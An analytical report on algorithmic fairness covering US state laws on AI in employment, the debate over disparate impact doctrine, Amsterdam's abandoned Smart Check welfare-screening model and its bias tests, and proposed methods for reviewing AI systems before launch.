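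Several states have passed their own laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, even if the discrimination is unintentional. The law also bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for these purposes. It does not require a bias audit, so an employer might not learn of a violation until someone complains.

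Under Connecticut's law, partly in force since October 2026, an employer's use of automated technology is no defence to a discrimination claim. Mills calls this the strictest such provision in any state. It may change little in practice, because blaming the software was already a poor defence under federal law. Employers must also tell the state whether large layoffs are related to AI or other technological change. That could reveal that software replaced the workers, but not whether software chose which workers to lay off, which is what Meta's employees want to know. Broader duties to notify applicants and workers start in October 2027.

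Colorado came closest to the European approach. A 2024 act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to carry out impact assessments. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. In December 2025, another executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and claimed that Colorado's might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results. In May 2026, the state replaced the act before it took effect.

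The new act, which starts in January 2027, drops the impact assessments and the duty of care. Instead, it requires companies to tell people that a system is involved, explain decisions that go against them, and let them correct errors or ask for human review. The reasonable-care standard belonged to the old act, although Mills attributes it to the new one. The change moves most of the work from the company to the applicant. An applicant rejected because of a wrong date of birth can have it corrected, but one rejected because the model gives an entire group lower scores will probably not find that out from an explanation of their own case.

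### Whether disparate impact rules are justified

According to the April 2025 order, disparate impact creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, and so pushes employers to consider race to protect themselves. This worry is partly reasonable. Groups can differ in education or experience for reasons the employer did not cause, and an accurate test will then select them at different rates. A cautious employer may aim for a ratio of 0.8 rather than defend a good test in court. Justice Scalia warned in *Ricci* that the doctrine might eventually conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it can require decisions based on race.

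But the claim about a presumption overstates the law. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court upheld the disparate-impact doctrine but ruled that plaintiffs must prove a particular policy caused the statistical imbalance. An employer can still win by showing that its requirement is job-related. The plaintiffs in the Workday case have not yet established the first step after nearly four years of litigation, which suggests that defendants do have a chance.

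Critics are also wrong to assume that a fairer result requires favouring a group. If the hospital tool had predicted illness instead of cost, it would have selected far more Black patients without using race. A disparate impact claim can push an organisation to look for such an alternative, but a rule against intentional discrimination gives it no reason to, because nobody chose cost in order to harm Black patients.

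The doctrine is less useful when no better alternative exists. If an accurate lending model rejects more people from a poorer group, and every other model would cause many more defaults, the lender will probably win, and the group will be no better off. Supporters can reply that the lender should at least have to show that it looked for an alternative. Without the doctrine, the lender would not have to explain the gap, and Mobley's case would have ended in July 2024, when Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

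## What early review has achieved

Europe's postponed duties for high-risk systems are based on the assumption that checks before launch prevent unfairness. Few organisations have tried this thoroughly and then shown outsiders the results. Amsterdam did both with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. The city tested it for bias, asked welfare recipients for advice, ran a live pilot and then dropped the project. Those involved still disagree about whether that was a success. The evidence for other methods of early review is much thinner and comes mostly from interviews and workshops.

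### The plan for Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city official's figures in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a Pulitzer Center article by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

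In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias. According to one document, the model would save €2.4 million a year, and up to 125 fewer people would face debt collection.

Officials knew about the childcare benefits scandal and chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that people can inspect. It scores each characteristic separately and adds up the scores. In a simplified example, an applicant might get 0.2 for having received benefits before, 0.1 for assets and 0.3 for the number of addresses on file. The total of 0.6 would exceed the city's threshold of 0.56, and an official could see that the number of addresses counted most. However, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) point out in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde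 inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* that how the model arrives at each score is still hard to explain.

The model used 15 characteristics, compared with more than 60 in Rotterdam. It left out sex, nationality and age, and its designers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

The prediction target was a weaker part of the plan. The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. If officials had wrongly suspected one group more than others, the model could learn to reproduce that bias. The training data also differed from the population the model would score. More than half of the cases in the data had the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A reviewer could have noticed both problems before anyone trained the model.

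### Experts approved and recipients objected

The city consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. It also assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, according to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register.

City staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, in autumn 2021, about two years after the design work began. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. It argued that analysing everyone's data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to treating age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. The developers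 removed age and some other variables but continued with the project.

The people most affected could therefore change the model's inputs, but they joined too late to influence the choice of problem, and the city did not reopen that choice when they objected. Elected city councillors heard about the project even later, in March 2023, when the pilot was about to start.

### Bias in the first version

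The city had to decide which errors to equalize across groups, and it chose the false positive share, which is the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. (The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among only those who don't warrant investigation.) Officials reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that each group should bear equally.

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first version on about a year of past applications. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the first version, from which this table follows:

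| | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. By precision, however, the model did worse for Dutch citizens, because a flag against one of them was more likely to be a mistake. ProPublica and Northpointe had disagreed about COMPAS because they, too, used measures that gave conflicting results.

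The city's measure also understates the risk to blameless people in a group where officials consider a large share worth investigating. The figures imply that this share was 60% for non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47% for Dutch ones. If the city had reduced the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, the same as for Dutch citizens, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a blameless Dutch one.

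The city also ran the bias test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers made the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others.

### Reweighting the training data

The developers knew the city would cancel the project unless they corrected the bias. They used reweighting, which makes some training cases count more than others.

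Suppose the training data contain 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of whom were worth investigating, and 100 people with non-Western nationalities, 60 of whom were. Even without nationality as an input, the model will tend to treat characteristics that are common in the second group as signs of risk. The developer can weaken this link by changing the weights:

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
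|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 50%, so a characteristic that only reveals nationality no longer helps the model predict the label.

Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions. Afterwards, the false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western nationalities. Internal tests also suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

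Reweighting widened other gaps. The difference in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The first version had already flagged blameless full-time parents more often than other blameless applicants, and that difference grew too. The city did not notice the disparity for parents because it had not tested for bias against them.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that balancing whole groups could hide bias against smaller groups within them. For example, a model could wrongly flag 20% of migrant women and non-migrant men, but only 10% of migrant men and non-migrant women. If the four groups were the same size, the rate would be 15% for migrants, non-migrants, women and men, so testing nationality and sex separately would not reveal the difference.

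### The live pilot

The model scored nearly 1,600 new applications between April and August 2023, though accounts differ on the exact months. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation, but an employee first checked whether one was warranted.

The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

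Lighthouse Reports suggests that the extra flags came from a threshold that was too low, probably because so many cases in the training data were worth investigating. The city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected, but the developers had reweighted only by nationality, so that would not obviously explain the result for women.

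Chance could also have played a part. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women, a rate 22% higher for women. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex, a gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time. The real numbers may have been more conclusive, but a pilot of this size can't reliably detect moderate differences.

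The city's research platform gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' accounts also differ. According to the joint article, a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but according to Lighthouse's description of its method, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would rule out a direct comparison. Lighthouse's findings deserve more weight on bias because it published its data and calculations. However, it relied on the city to run the tests on confidential records, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The model clearly did not meet the city's own goals, but it is less certain whether it was any better than the caseworkers.

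### Why the city stopped

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year to test and improve the model, but he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating". In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended ending the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify the risk.

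Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He told councillors afterwards that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that political pressure had been growing. The city council agreed to the decision in April 2024. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

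According to openresearch.amsterdam, the official reason was that the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. No model or caseworker could meet that standard. A test can only show that a gap is probably smaller than some limit. With an agreed limit and a large enough pilot, the city could have distinguished a biased model from an inconclusive test.

### Whether the review worked

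Defenders of the process can point out that Amsterdam found bias in the first version of its model before it affected anyone, and stopped using the second after a few months. Rotterdam, by contrast, used its model for about four years. Amsterdam also released its code and documents as soon as a journalist asked for them.

The decisive evidence against the project came from a limited live trial, not from the early checks. The experts had approved the plan, and the reweighted model had passed the city's bias test. According to the city's Algorithm Register entry, the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and finds suspicious applications better than staff do. The entry still contains both claims, although it now lists the model as out of use. The trial results mattered because an official had both the power to end the project and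 a political reason to do so. Amsterdam is therefore better evidence for live trials than for approval on paper.

Critics conclude instead that the city should never have started. The Participation Council had advised the city to stop 20 months before it did. De Zwart argues that it is wrong to use data on people's past behaviour to judge what they will do, and that the city used every recommended tool on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

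The pilot's failure doesn't prove this, because a model with a clearer target and a higher threshold might have done better, and de Zwart would presumably have objected to that one too. But the critics are right that the city examined the model much more closely than the decision to build it. Meuwese and colleagues, who all have roles at Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that assesses such systems, say Amsterdam took more care than Rotterdam. But they find it unclear why Amsterdam chose machine learning and did not consider simpler rules that officials could explain more easily.

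Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thinks the many protocols obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. De Zwart suggests the city could instead look for people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. A false positive in such a system might mean an unnecessary letter rather than a home visit from an investigator.

### The bias that remained

The city dropped Smart Check and went back to relying on caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, says this was also a decision, although people did not treat it as one. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why AI systems should have to meet a higher standard than people.

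The objection is hard to answer as long as nobody tests the caseworkers regularly. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. In an unfinished letter to the city council from about 2024, Gemeente Amsterdam, the city government, says that a second person checks every decision on an application and that staff can take a course on working without prejudice. The letter mentions no similar check on whom caseworkers send for investigation, and neither safeguard would show whether women still face more needless investigations than men.

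The Participation Council's position is consistent, since Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, says the group had always called the existing system discriminatory. The city could accept both arguments by leaving the model out of use and again applying the test it developed for Smart Check to its caseworkers. Investigators would have to recheck a sample of flagged applications from time to time, as they did in 2022.

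### An audit method and a checklist

Amsterdam tried its review on a real system. Researchers have proposed several general methods for early review, but have mostly tested them on imaginary products or by asking practitioners for their views.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) describes an internal audit that follows a system through its development. Auditors first examine the intended use and the harm it could do. They then identify the people involved, collect documents such as datasheets and model cards, test the system and compare the results with the company's principles before launch. Unlike outside auditors, they can ask for a different prediction target while the developers are still choosing one.

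The paper illustrates the method with two hypothetical products, a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and a tool for screening reports of child abuse. The examples show what an auditor would do at each step, but not whether a company would act on the findings or whether the finished product would be fairer.

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, which they describe in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. It covers a product from the first idea to changes after launch. The participants drew on their experience with real products, so the checklist reflects problems that teams face. However, the study did not compare products built with the checklist to products built without it. A checklist also can't help if its users skip the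 fairness questions, as Nahar and colleagues saw one data scientist do with a similar template.

### Screening ideas before development

A more recent method starts even earlier, when a company is deciding what to build. Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) argue in *Making the Right Thing* that reviewers usually try to improve one planned system, whereas a team that compares several ideas can drop the worst before spending much on them.

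Each idea gets a card listing what the system would do, the data it would need, who would pay for it, who would use it and who else it would affect. Team members rate the idea on 15 questions about value, cost, errors and harm. They then discuss their ratings and place the idea on a chart of risk against benefit.

The researchers tried this with 15 professionals, split into four teams for 90-minute online workshops. The teams acted as staff of a fictional education company and judged six ideas the researchers had prepared. The invitations did not mention ethics, which reduces the chance that only people who already cared about it took part.

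All four teams rated the same two ideas as high risk and low benefit: a system that graded teachers from classroom video, test scores and student evaluations, and one that monitored pupils' faces and movements for signs of cheating. They decided that the grading system's harm to teachers outweighed the possible financial gain, even though teachers would neither buy nor use it. They generally favoured a career adviser and a programming tutor, but warned that historical job data could make the career advice biased.

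The agreement is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers had chosen ideas with a wide range of risks, drawing partly on a database of AI incidents, and a camera that flags nervousness as cheating is an obvious candidate for rejection. Using cost to measure illness looks much more reasonable, so it would have been a harder test. The participants also had no stake in the ideas, whereas a real team may have to reject its manager's favourite. Since nobody built any of the six products, the workshops can't show whether the ideas the teams preferred would have turned out fair.

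Most of the participants said they had no say in which new products their employers developed. Those who did have a say reported that board members or investors often overruled them in favour of ambitious, risky ideas. A company that gave this method only to its designers and engineers would often fail to reach the people who make these decisions.

### The shortage of outcome studies

Few studies measure whether early review makes finished systems fairer. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of real decisions in a public employment system, notes that independent evaluations of public-sector AI in use are comparatively rare. It cites, for example, research on Germany's employment service that used real administrative data but tested models the service had not deployed. The audit measures how outcomes differ between groups at different stages of recruitment and over time. Judging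 early review requires this kind of evidence, but the audit did not test early review.

Changing what the American health-care score predicted removed most of its measured bias on existing records, which gives early review some indirect support.

A simple comparison between reviewed and unreviewed systems could easily mislead. Teams that agree to an early review may already be more careful, which would make the review look more effective than it is. A comparison that counts only systems that reach the public would also miss those that review stopped, such as Amsterdam's model.

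A large organisation could avoid the first problem by choosing at random which projects get an early review, and the second by following every project, including those it cancels. If 20% of projects normally produced an unfair system and early review halved that share, researchers would need about 200 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few organisations start that many comparable projects, but cities that buy or build similar welfare systems could pool theirs.
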